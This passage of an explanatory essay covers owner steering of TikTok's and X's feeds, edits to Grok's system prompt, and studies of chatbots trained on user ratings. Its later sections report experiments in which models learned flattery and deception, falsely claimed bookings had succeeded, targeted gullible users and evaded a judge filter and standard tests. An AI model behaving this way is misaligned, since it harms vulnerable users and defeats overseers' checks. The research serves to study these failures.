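TikTok called the fear of manipulation speculative. The American version of its recommendation engine ran on servers owned by Oracle, a US cloud company, and a US subsidiary had to approve any decision to promote or demote content in that version. TikTok had also offered to let Oracle inspect its source code and to let the government shut the app down in certain circumstances.

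Officials rejected this offer because they didn't trust ByteDance to keep to it. They also argued that even if Oracle could check every line of code, China could exert influence through commercial features that a code review wouldn't reveal. Heating seems an obvious example, since the code looks the same whichever videos staff choose.

The appeals court sided with the government and found it "striking" that TikTok never squarely denied having manipulated content at China's direction. This is some evidence about what TikTok did abroad, but little about what it did in the United States, where the government admitted it had no specific evidence of manipulation.

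The law regulated who controlled the feed but not its content. The D.C. Circuit pointed out that new owners could legally show people the same mix of videos as before.

### What the Supreme Court left undecided

In January 2025, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law without dissent in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*. The justices held that keeping Americans' personal data from China was an important enough interest to justify the law, and that Congress would have passed it for that reason alone, so they didn't decide whether the fear of covert manipulation could justify it. The appeals court had treated that fear as a compelling reason in its own right.

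Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, was glad that his colleagues had not endorsed the manipulation argument. "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion,'" he wrote. His reason was that journalists and publishers also make choices they don't fully explain. Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought TikTok was plainly expressing itself when it selected and arranged videos, a point the majority only assumed.

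Gorsuch's comparison works less well for personalized feeds. Everyone who buys a newspaper gets the same front page, so critics can compare it with a rival's and complain about what is missing, but nobody outside TikTok can see all of its feeds.

### Looking for a tilt towards China

Researchers had already tried to find out whether TikTok was hiding material that embarrassed Beijing. The Network Contagion Research Institute's *A Tik-Tok-ing Timebomb* (2023) compared how often hashtags appeared on Instagram and TikTok. Instagram had about twice as many posts on general politics and pop culture, roughly in line with its larger number of users, but more than ten times as many on subjects sensitive to the Chinese government. The institute thought there was a strong possibility that TikTok was promoting or suppressing content to suit Beijing.

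Reason's *The Big Flaws in That Study Suggesting That China Manipulates TikTok Topics* and the Cato Institute both criticized the study's design. One problem with counting hashtags is that Instagram is seven years older than TikTok. Suppose a protest in 2012 produced 800 Instagram posts, and people have since added 200 on Instagram and 100 on TikTok. Instagram would have ten times as many posts as TikTok, even though TikTok had suppressed nothing.

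A later study by the same group, Finkelstein, Yanovsky and colleagues' *Information manipulation on TikTok* (2025), used new accounts on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube to look for material on Tibet, Tiananmen Square and the Uyghurs. The 24 accounts imitated American teenagers, according to The Columbian's *TikTok shows less anti-China content than rivals, study finds*. Material critical of China was much harder to find on TikTok. This comparison is less vulnerable than the group's earlier method to differences in the platforms' ages, but it can't fully separate suppression by TikTok from a smaller supply of critical videos, because activists who expect TikTok to bury their videos may post them elsewhere.

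### Partisan videos in the 2024 election

A larger audit, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), tested whether TikTok favored one American party over the other. Each week from April to November 2024, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues set up 21 phones with new accounts that posed as people in their early twenties in New York, Texas or Georgia. Most accounts first watched up to 400 videos from either Democratic or Republican channels. For the next six days, they watched up to ten seconds of each video that TikTok recommended. Of 567 runs, 323 were usable, and these produced more than 280,000 recommendations. Three language models classified the politics of the videos that had English transcripts, about a quarter of the total, by majority vote.

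Nature published the final version in 2026 as *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*. Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content that matched their politics than Democratic accounts did, while Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more from the other side. Most of the difference came from videos attacking one of the parties. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* reports that Democratic accounts saw anti-Democratic videos 14.2% of the time, whereas Republican accounts saw anti-Republican videos 5.8% of the time.

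To test whether popularity explained the tilt towards Republican videos, the researchers simulated 48 feeds that picked videos at random, with better odds for those that had more likes, comments, followers or other signs of popularity. None tilted as far towards Republicans as the real feed, and most measures of popularity would have favoured Democrats. The best combination of likes, comments, plays and shares explained only 5.7% of the gap.

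The researchers also checked whether Democrats engaged more with Republican videos than Republicans did with Democratic ones. Judging by the comments, they didn't.

These tests cover only what outsiders can count, which excludes how long people watch before they swipe. If many Democrats watch attacks on their party to the end without liking or commenting, TikTok's ranker may learn to show such videos to other Democrats. Biswas, Sabet and Lin (2025), in *Toxic politics and TikTok engagement in the 2024 U.S. election*, analysed 51,680 political videos and found that toxic and partisan ones consistently drew more engagement. Posts about immigration attracted particular attention, and immigration was one of the subjects on which Democratic accounts were most likely to get Republican videos. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that no hidden measure is likely to be lopsided enough to explain the gap,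 but only TikTok can check this.

What creators uploaded may also explain part of the pattern. The audit classified 2,535 distinct recommended videos as favouring Republicans and 1,844 as favouring Democrats, but it didn't measure how many of each kind were available on TikTok. The Democratic channels used to train the accounts also belonged more often to officeholders, and the Republican ones to independent creators, so TikTok may have been responding to a taste for influencers as well as to party.

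The team doesn't claim that TikTok favoured Republicans on purpose. Yasir Zaki, one of the researchers, said it had documented "a pattern in outcomes, not intent" (Dolan, 2026, *TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election, study finds*). Donald Trump had come out against a ban during the campaign, which gave ByteDance a motive to help him, but that doesn't show that it did. The audit also measured only which videos accounts were shown, not whether those videos changed anyone's vote.

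The team had planned to collect data until after the inauguration in January 2025, but after 11 November TikTok got better at detecting bots and the researchers could collect no more.

### The new owners

The sale closed on 22 January 2026. According to *The TikTok saga* (Sifaoui, 2026), Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investment company MGX each hold 15% of the new joint venture, and other non-Chinese investors hold most of the rest. ByteDance keeps 19.9%, just below the 20% at which the law considers a company foreign-controlled. In July, government lawyers concluded that federal agencies could use TikTok again. In *bytedance*, a collection of Techdirt posts, Masnick, Bode and Gellis mock this conclusion because an earlier law bans the app from government devices if ByteDance or a company it owns provides it.

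ByteDance also still owns the algorithm. New America's *Trump's TikTok Deal Is Less About Security, and More About Consolidating Power* (2026) explains that the joint venture licenses it and retrains it on data from American users. Oracle can audit the algorithm but, Sifaoui writes, can't unilaterally change how it works or block updates that come from ByteDance's intellectual property. The 2024 law ruled out "any cooperation" with ByteDance on operating a recommendation algorithm. It is debatable whether a licence counts as cooperation, and the law leaves that decision to the president.

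Retraining makes any later tilt harder to interpret. If Americans watch more videos from one party than users elsewhere do, a model retrained on their behaviour may show more of that party's videos without anyone intending it, and an owner who tilted the feed deliberately could blame the retraining.

### Politics, recipes and the Oscars

Within days of the sale, users accused TikTok of censorship. Some said they couldn't post criticism of Trump or Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), or that such videos got no views. Others said the app was hiding videos about Alex Pretti, a protester who had just been shot dead in Minneapolis. Many blamed Larry Ellison of Oracle, an ally of Trump. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called for an investigation.

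Eight academics, several of them from New York University's Center for Social Media, AI, and Politics, tested these claims in Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* (2026). They compared the number of public posts containing words such as "ice", "alex pretti", "trump" and "epstein" with the number containing "recipe" or "oscar". If the new owners had been suppressing politics, only the political posts should have fallen, but posts on every subject dropped to almost zero on 25 January. Posts about ICE and the Minneapolis shootings recovered about a day later, and views followed a similar pattern.

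An outage explains this much better than political censorship, because a political censor would have no reason to hide recipes. TikTok had reported a server failure that day, and a winter storm was causing power cuts in the region of Virginia where Oracle has three data centres.

The comparison is good evidence against mass suppression, but it could miss subtler manipulation. If the most critical videos about ICE normally got 5% of all views on the subject and the owners had halved their reach, total views on the subject would have fallen by only 2.5%, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary daily variation. The researchers acknowledge that TikTok could have hidden small numbers of posts, or replaced anti-Trump posts with pro-Trump ones that used the same words. They also couldn't see individual feeds or private messages, where users said TikTok was blocking the word "Epstein".

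TikTok said it had not changed the algorithm since the sale. But Benjamin Guinaudeau, one of the researchers, told NPR that outsiders have no way to check the company's claims about such changes (*Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary*, Michigan Public, 2026).

The researchers also warn that false accusations can encourage real censorship, through what they call the "suspect's dividend". If people will accuse a company of favouring the government whatever it does, its reputation suffers either way, so it may as well favour the government and get the benefits. Many users downloaded rival apps that January, so the suspicion did real damage. But the dividend depends on people being unable to tell an honest company from a dishonest one. If researchers could inspect the feed, their findings could help clear an honest owner.

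### Who can hold the new owners to account?

American owners are easier to investigate than ByteDance. US courts can order them to hand over documents and testify, which is how much of the evidence about Meta became public. The courts would have more trouble questioning engineers in Beijing. If the new owners lied about changing the algorithm, they could face a deception case like the one Meta lost in New Mexico. The D.C. Circuit also said that the First Amendment forbids the US government from controlling a platform the way the government feared China could.

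But the First Amendment restricts governments, not private owners. If Ellison and his partners decided on their own to favour one party, a court would probably treat the decision as protected speech. They would have a stronger defence than ByteDance had, because the U.S. Supreme Court noted that what ByteDance expresses abroad has no First Amendment protection.

Voters are also a weak check, because they can remove a president but not a shareholder. Anupam Chander, a law professor at Georgetown University, points out that the law in effect let the president choose the new owners. Owners who depend on a president's goodwill have a reason to please him without being told to, and a court would struggle to find an order to strike down.

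The sale therefore mostly transferred the ability to steer TikTok's feed rather than removing it. It made a secret order from Beijing less likely to succeed, although ByteDance's continuing role in the algorithm limits that gain. Chander suggests that the new owners could show their neutrality by welcoming academic researchers and hiring well-respected liberals. Giving researchers access would be more useful, because it would also help detect bias that nobody at the company intended.

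## Owner interventions at X and in Grok

There is good evidence that someone at X used their power over the feed, whereas nobody has shown that either set of TikTok's owners did so. According to people inside the company, then called Twitter, engineers changed its ranking in February 2023 so that Elon Musk's posts appeared above everyone else's. In 2025 someone at xAI, Musk's AI company, repeatedly edited the instructions given to its chatbot, Grok, and the edits changed how Grok answered political questions. It is much less clear who ordered these edits and why.

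### A multiplier for one account

On 12 February 2023, the day of the Super Bowl, Musk and President Joe Biden both tweeted their support for the Philadelphia Eagles. Biden's tweet got nearly 29 million views, while Musk's got about 9.1 million before he deleted it. Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, which relies on interviews with insiders and on internal documents, describes what happened next. Musk flew back to the Bay Area that night, and about 80 people worked on the problem. His deputies had told the engineers that they would lose their jobs if they didn't fix it. By Monday afternoon the engineers had made three changes:

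- The software approved all of Musk's tweets automatically, so they skipped the filters that other people's tweets had to pass.
- It exempted his account from the rules that stop one person from flooding the feed.
- It boosted his tweets' scores by a factor of 1,000.

In the first section's owner-set feed, a weight of 1.5 was enough to double the number of hostile posts. With a weight of 1,000, a tweet that a reader has a 0.1% chance of clicking scores 0.001 × 1,000 = 1, the same as an ordinary tweet that the reader is certain to click. Users who opened the app that Monday, many of whom didn't follow Musk, found a dozen or more of his tweets and replies. By the time Platformer published its story on Tuesday, the company had lowered the weight but not removed it.

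The engineers did have a technical reason to change something, because some of them estimated that Musk's tweets were appearing only about half as often as they should have. Correcting that would have meant doubling his reach, which should not have required a factor of 1,000.

*Elon Musk says Twitter will sue a ‘disgruntled employee’* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Musk called the story bogus and said that his likes and views over the previous six months disproved it. But he admitted that a bug had briefly made replies as prominent as ordinary tweets. The two reporters stood by their work.

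Outside data support part of their account. Gravino, Lo Sardo and Brugnoli (2024), in *Cross-platform impact of social media algorithmic adjustments on public discourse*, compared view counts for Musk's and Biden's tweets with those from the first week of February. Between 13 and 16 February, the running average of Musk's views reached four standard deviations above its earlier level, while Biden's showed no such rise. People who saw Musk's tweets were no more likely than before to like them, so he got more likes because more people saw the tweets.

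These figures are hard to reconcile with Musk's claim that nothing had raised his tweets above normal levels. They don't rule out the bug, which would also have increased his views but done little for an account that seldom replied. But the bug doesn't explain why insiders described a multiplier that applied only to him.

Interactions with Musk also seem to have increased other accounts' reach. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) used data from before Twitter became X and found that an interaction with Musk was the strongest positive predictor of how widely the algorithm showed an account. Such an interaction was associated with about four extra viewers per 1,000 users. This may not have required any intervention, because a reply from someone with 129 million followers attracts attention, and an algorithm that optimizes for engagement would then show the account to more people.

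### The jump of July 2024

Musk endorsed Donald Trump on 13 July 2024, shortly after a gunman tried to assassinate Trump. Australian media researchers Graham and Andrejevic (2024) found that engagement with Musk's posts jumped at about the same time. They used data from January to late October to look for the date on which engagement shifted to a new level, and compared Musk's account with those of other prominent political figures, including Tucker Carlson, Bernie Sanders and Kamala Harris.

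| Increase after mid-July | Musk | Other accounts | Musk's extra growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | 138% | 57% | 52% |
| Retweets | 238% | 152% | 34% |
| Likes | 186% | 130% | 24% |

The last column divides Musk's growth factor by the comparison accounts'. For views, this is 2.38/1.57 = 1.52, so his growth factor was 52% larger than theirs. By this measure, his boost was largest in views, although Graham and Andrejevic thought it was most notable in retweets and likes. One would expect the largest boost to be in views if X had shown his posts to more people regardless of how much they liked them.

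One would also expect this if many people had become curious about Musk. In little more than a week, Trump survived the shooting, the Republicans held their convention and Biden withdrew from the race. The other accounts' owners were posting during the same events, but Musk was the world's richest man and had just endorsed Trump. He later gave more than $100 million to a pro-Trump group. An algorithm that ranks posts by engagement would have amplified the interest in him without any new instruction. Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election* quotes the study's abstract, which describes a shift that affected every account the researchers examined. X may have changed its ranking for everyone that month, or more people may simply have been reading about politics.

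Proving an edit would require X's record of code changes, or evidence that Musk's posts outranked others with the same predicted engagement. Graham and Andrejevic acknowledge that nobody can be sure without access to X's systems. They say it would be surprising if Musk were not tilting the platform towards Trump, but they base this on what he reportedly did in 2023, not on the 2024 figures. X did not reply to a request for comment on the research.

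### Rewriting Grok's instructions

A system prompt is a set of instructions, usually hidden from users, that a chatbot's developer places before every conversation. The instructions might be to answer concisely or to decline certain requests. The model processes them along with the user's question, so adding a sentence to the prompt can change its answers to everyone at once.

Editing a chatbot's prompt takes a few minutes of typing, which is less work than any other method of steering it. Changing a model through human feedback means collecting ratings and training it again. In 2024 the AI company Anthropic made a version of its chatbot Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. To do this, its researchers had to find the parts of the network that represented the bridge and amplify them. Editing a prompt is also crude, because an instruction meant for one subject can affect answers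 on others.

X users can tag Grok in a post to ask it questions, and many had begun using it to settle arguments. In February 2025, users discovered that its system prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed the instruction. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the company blamed a former OpenAI employee who "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet".

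At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone edited the prompt again. For several hours, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, when people asked about a baseball player's salary or a picture of a dog. xAI later said that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against company policy. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, whoever made the edit had bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised to tighten that process, set up a 24-hour monitoring team and publish its system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub.

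On 15 May, Grok also cast doubt on whether the Nazis had murdered six million Jews. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests this may have been an accident, because the edited prompt reportedly included an instruction to be sceptical of mainstream narratives in general. If so, a deliberate edit about South Africa unintentionally changed Grok's answers on another subject. But the evidence is weak, because the supposed wording came from Grok itself, and chatbots often make such things up. When CNBC asked Grok whether its developers had programmed it to promote "white genocide", it replied that they hadn't.

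In July xAI changed the prompt openly. The new version told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, describes an answer in which Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of the AI education group CivAI, attributed the shift to the new prompt. The timing supports his explanation, but a few striking answers can't show how far Grok moved on average. On 8 July Grok praised Adolf Hitler in replies on X, and xAI removed the line about political incorrectness.

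### Steering that leaves fewer traces

The May edit was easy to trace. The strange answers began within hours of it, too suddenly to be the result of a gradual change in what people were asking. They were unrelated to the questions, so Grok could not have been responding to its users' interests. The company could inspect the written prompt, and it admitted that someone had changed it.

If xAI had instead told its human raters to prefer answers harsher on immigration, or had added more articles with that slant to the training data, the change would have arrived with a new version of the model, alongside thousands of others. Grok would have discussed immigration only when someone asked about it, and nobody could have found the change by reading the prompt.

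Outsiders could still have detected a change. If the share of hostile answers to a set of questions about immigration rose from 40% to 50%, an auditor would need only about 400 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. That is far fewer than the 11,000 videos needed in the TikTok example, and anyone can put the same questions to a chatbot. Identifying the cause would be much harder, because new data, new raters or a political decision could each produce the same ten-point rise.

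The Decoder reports that in tests in April 2025, Grok was still giving softened answers about Musk, Trump and misinformation, although xAI had removed the February instruction. The Decoder suspects that xAI was using other controls, such as further training, but retraining for an unrelated purpose could also explain the answers. When someone called for more transparency about such controls, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin replied, "Good point".

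Musk has also publicly tried to influence Grok's training. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) lists a post in which he asked users for "divisive facts" to train it on, describing these as politically incorrect but true. Outsiders can't tell which replies xAI used or what difference they made. The audit also lists his announcement that a lightweight version of Grok would replace X's recommendation algorithm. A political slant that Grok picked up in training could then affect which posts people see, even if no line of code favours a party or person.

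### Who gave the order?

xAI's admissions establish that someone altered Grok in February and May 2025, but not who wanted it done. Musk often repeats claims about the persecution of white South Africans, and he did so again the day after the May incident. That gives him a possible motive, but an employee might have made the edit to please him, or to embarrass him. The word "unauthorized" doesn't settle the matter either, because it comes from a company that Musk controls. Access logs and internal messages could show who made the edit and whether anyone had asked for it, but xAI has not named the person.

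The July prompt is different because xAI published it, so the company is responsible for the wording whoever wrote it. Musk had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media", which fits the new instruction to treat the media as biased, but Quiroz-Gutierrez found it unclear whether he was behind the change. His role is best documented in the 2023 boost, which insiders said he demanded because he wanted more people to see his tweets, a different aim from changing their politics.

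### The French investigation

French prosecutors are trying to establish this kind of intent. In January 2025 a member of parliament and a senior public official reported X to the cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutor's office, alleging that someone was using its algorithm for foreign interference. In July the office ordered an investigation into two suspected offences, both as part of an organized group: altering the operation of a data processing system and fraudulently extracting data from one (Parquet de Paris, 2025).

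X "categorically denies" the allegations, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. The company called the investigation politically motivated, said it still did not know the specific claims, and accused the authorities of distorting French law to restrict free speech. Prosecutors had asked for access to the algorithm and promised that only the investigators would see it.

The case has since grown. In February 2026 police searched X's Paris office, and prosecutors summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to voluntary interviews on 20 April, which neither attended. On 6 May the Parquet de Paris (2026) handed the case to investigating judges, listing nine suspected offences. Altering the system is still one of them, but most of the others concern separate matters, such as child sexual abuse images, sexual deepfakes and Holocaust denial "facilitated" by Grok.

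The office asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, a step short of a trial. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) explains that if any of them ignores a summons, the judges can issue a warrant with the same effect. According to Noude's *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (2026), the head of the cybercrime section, Johanna Brousse, was still calling in late August, in a forthcoming book, for Musk to be placed under formal investigation.

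French criminal law requires intent for most serious offences, including this one. Showing that X's feed favours one side would not be enough, since that could be a by-product of ranking for engagement. Prosecutors would need something like the 2023 multiplier, along with messages showing why someone added it. They may also have to persuade a court that a 1980s law written to deal with computer fraud applies to a company that changes its own software. Because the case now covers so much else, it could end in convictions without settling whether anyone rigged the algorithm.

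### Effects that nobody measured

No one has measured whether any of these edits changed users' opinions. The rightward shift that Gauthier and colleagues found was an effect of X's whole algorithm, measured months after the 2023 boost, so it can't be attributed to any particular edit.

Gravino and colleagues came closest, by tracking words from Musk's tweets on other platforms. During the boost, those words spread 70% further in Instagram posts about him than in the previous eight days, and 62% further in Facebook posts about him. This shows that more people were discussing what he wrote, but not that they agreed with him. Some plainly didn't, since use of #BlockElon rose more than tenfold.

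xAI could test a new prompt before adopting it by giving it to a random half of Grok's users and asking both halves about the subject a few weeks later. The May edit lasted only hours and produced answers so odd that many readers must have distrusted them, so it probably changed few minds. The July instruction about the media was more likely to have an effect, because it influenced answers to questions that people had actually asked.

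## Chatbots trained on user approval

Less than three weeks before someone edited Grok's prompt to make it bring up South Africa, a new version of ChatGPT began flattering users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI had changed the model's training, partly by rewarding answers that users gave a thumbs-up, but nobody had told the model to flatter anyone. Experiments suggest that this kind of reward can also teach a model to deceive people, and to do so only with those who are easiest to fool.

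### How ratings reward flattery

A chatbot can earn a better rating by giving a better answer, but also by flattering the person, hiding a mistake until after the rating, or changing what the person wants so that its answer suits them. Ratings are gameable if a system can raise them by misleading, flattering or harming the people who give them. A thumbs-up doesn't show how the chatbot earned it, and people usually give it long before they find out whether the advice was good.

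Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests. Developers normally combine user ratings with other reward signals, and how sycophantic the model becomes depends on how much weight each signal gets. Suppose a man asks whether to put his savings into a friend's restaurant. A candid answer scores 0.9 on the developer's main measure of quality and 0.6 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.8. If the main measure has 80% of the weight, the candid answer wins by 0.84 to 0.72. If its weight falls to 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.76 to 0.72. Training then makes flattery more likely, although the developer's idea of a good answer hasn't changed.

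### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company's shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put the number of people using ChatGPT each week at about 500 million.

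The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not say how much weight each change carried, so it is unclear how much of the problem came from the ratings.

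The company had some warning:

- Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while".
- Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the tests before a launch.
- Some expert testers said that the new model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style and didn't specifically mention sycophancy.

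The model did well on the standard evaluations, none of which measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI sided with those users over the testers and launched the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The A/B test was unlikely to catch the sycophancy because it relied on users' approval, which the model had been rewarded for winning during training.

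By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The flattery was almost certainly unintended. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. On the Model Penal Code's scale, the launch looks negligent, because a competent team that had discussed the risk would have tested for it. A few testers' vague unease is thin evidence of recklessness. Nor was it knowing tolerance, like Facebook's decision to keep boosting reshares, because OpenAI removed the update within days of recognising the problem. (Public complaints gave OpenAI another reason to act quickly.)

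### Training on nothing but ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model learns when user ratings are its only reward. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe and that is now far behind the best systems. In each round, the model talked with users simulated by other language models, which gave its answers a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the model to produce more answers like the popular ones and fewer like the unpopular ones, and used the updated model in the next round. The conversations started from 128,000 prompts in four settings.

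| Setting | Starting prompts | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants support for a harmful habit, such as drug use | 76,800 | To encourage the habit, sometimes with practical tips |
| A user wants to book a trip, but the booking tool fails | 12,800 | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | 25,600 | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
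| A user asks a political question that reveals their opinion | 12,800 | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Before this training, the model almost always behaved well, except in some of its advice to undecided users. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. The same happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the Llama model.

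The setting with undecided users is the closest to the simulations in which recommenders changed people's opinions to get more clicks. Users who went ahead with the harmful act enjoyed it and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model got higher ratings by changing what users did. Williams and colleagues concede that this setting is unrealistic.

### When only 2% of users are gullible

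In the first version of the experiment, every user rewarded bad behaviour. Real people who ask for help with a drug problem often prefer a hard truth, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy-like conversations with a mixture of users. Most were independent and rated good advice highly. The rest were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and rated it highly when it encouraged them.

Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to identify them from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving everyone else sound advice. It still did this when the descriptions didn't call anyone gullible, so it could evidently use other cues.

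A hypothetical example shows why training favours this. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users are gullible. Of those 20, 90% approve of encouragement and 30% approve of honest advice. Of the other 980, 10% approve of encouragement and 80% approve of honest advice.

| How the model behaves | Thumbs-ups from 1,000 users |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 98 + 18 = 116 |
| Gives everyone honest advice | 784 + 6 = 790 |
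| Encourages only the gullible users | 784 + 18 = 802 |

Targeting gullible users gets only 12 more thumbs-ups than honesty, a gain of 1.5%, but that is still more than any other strategy gets. It is also hard to notice, because a tester who read 30 random conversations would have a 55% chance of seeing no gullible users. GPT-4o's flattery was much easier to detect because it affected users in general.

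### Safeguards that backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the harm by mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training data. This had little effect in the therapy-like conversations, even when these examples made up 75% of the data.

A second model, GPT-4o-mini, then acted as a judge and removed harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked well everywhere. In the booking conversations, it stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, a lie travellers would have discovered anyway. The model instead learned to put people off the trip, for example by mentioning bad weather in New York, and the judge often missed this. In the therapy-like and political conversations, the judge caught most of the harmful answers, but the model learned to behave badly from the borderline ones that remained.

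Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the harmful training, and they showed none for the model trained with a user population that was 2% gullible. Adding the safety examples improved the scores of models that were still doing harm. A company that relied on those tests could have concluded that its safeguard had worked.

The users were all simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them gullible. The experiment therefore shows what training does when ratings can be gamed, but not how common such ratings are. Williams and colleagues reply that the problem can arise even if only a small minority of people rate this way, and that testing these conversations on real users could be unethical. They also cite a 2024 study by Wen and others in which training on human feedback made models better at convincing real people that wrong answers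 were right. That study supports the general mechanism, but its tasks had lower stakes and did not involve targeting vulnerable users.

Ratings were also the model's only reward. OpenAI used many signals, so its models had less to gain from pleasing users at any cost.

### Competing for customers, votes and attention

Companies also have reasons to train models on sales or engagement. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people chose between them. They then trained the model on the winning versions and, in one variant, also on the simulated people's comments. The results below are for the variant that included comments. The win rate is how often the trained model beat the original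 model, so 50% would mean no improvement.

| Task and model | Win rate | Misleading or false content, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. But the increases in the sales task were small in absolute terms, about three or four more misleading pitches per 1,024 products. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate, so competition doesn't always reward lying.

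The paper's summary makes the trade-off look neater than it was. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing from a different training method. In the run that produced the 6.3% gain, deception rose by 5.7%. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation.

El and Zou also showed pairs of sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. The training had therefore made the pitches more appealing to humans too, though this doesn't show that the misleading claims were the reason.

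### What flattery does to people

The best evidence on how sycophancy affects people comes from three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 of them to recall a real conflict and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot endorsed some participants' actions and disapproved of the others'.

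Afterwards, people who had talked with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The published confidence intervals imply effects of about 0.6 and 0.3 standard deviations. Both are far larger than the 0.02 in Facebook's emotional contagion experiment, but Cheng and colleagues asked people about a conversation they had just finished.

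In the other two experiments, people imagined being in someone else's dispute and read a single reply. The effects on feeling in the right were larger, at 2.04 and 1.53 points. People also wrote a letter to the other person in the dispute, and 50% apologised or admitted fault after a sycophantic reply, compared with 75% after a critical one. A warmer or colder tone made no detectable difference to their judgments, nor did telling them a human had written the reply.

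Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and said they were more likely to return to their source. Some called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "honest". A model trained on these ratings would have learned to side with the participants.

These figures compare flattery with criticism because there was no neutral group, so some of the gap may come from critical replies making people more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The participants who discussed their own conflicts might have been right, in which case agreeing with them did no harm. The experiments measured intentions immediately afterwards and did not check whether people later apologised.

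Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 models already available to the public. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The community had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The models tested included GPT-4o and Llama 3, which newer models have since overtaken.

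### How Claude's users rated harmful conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and two other institutions, looked for similar problems in real use. For *Who's in Charge?*, they had a language model classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, replace their own moral judgments, or lead them to act against their values.

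Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed delusions or made things up, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 cases daily. If moderate cases are included, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had some potential for distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software.

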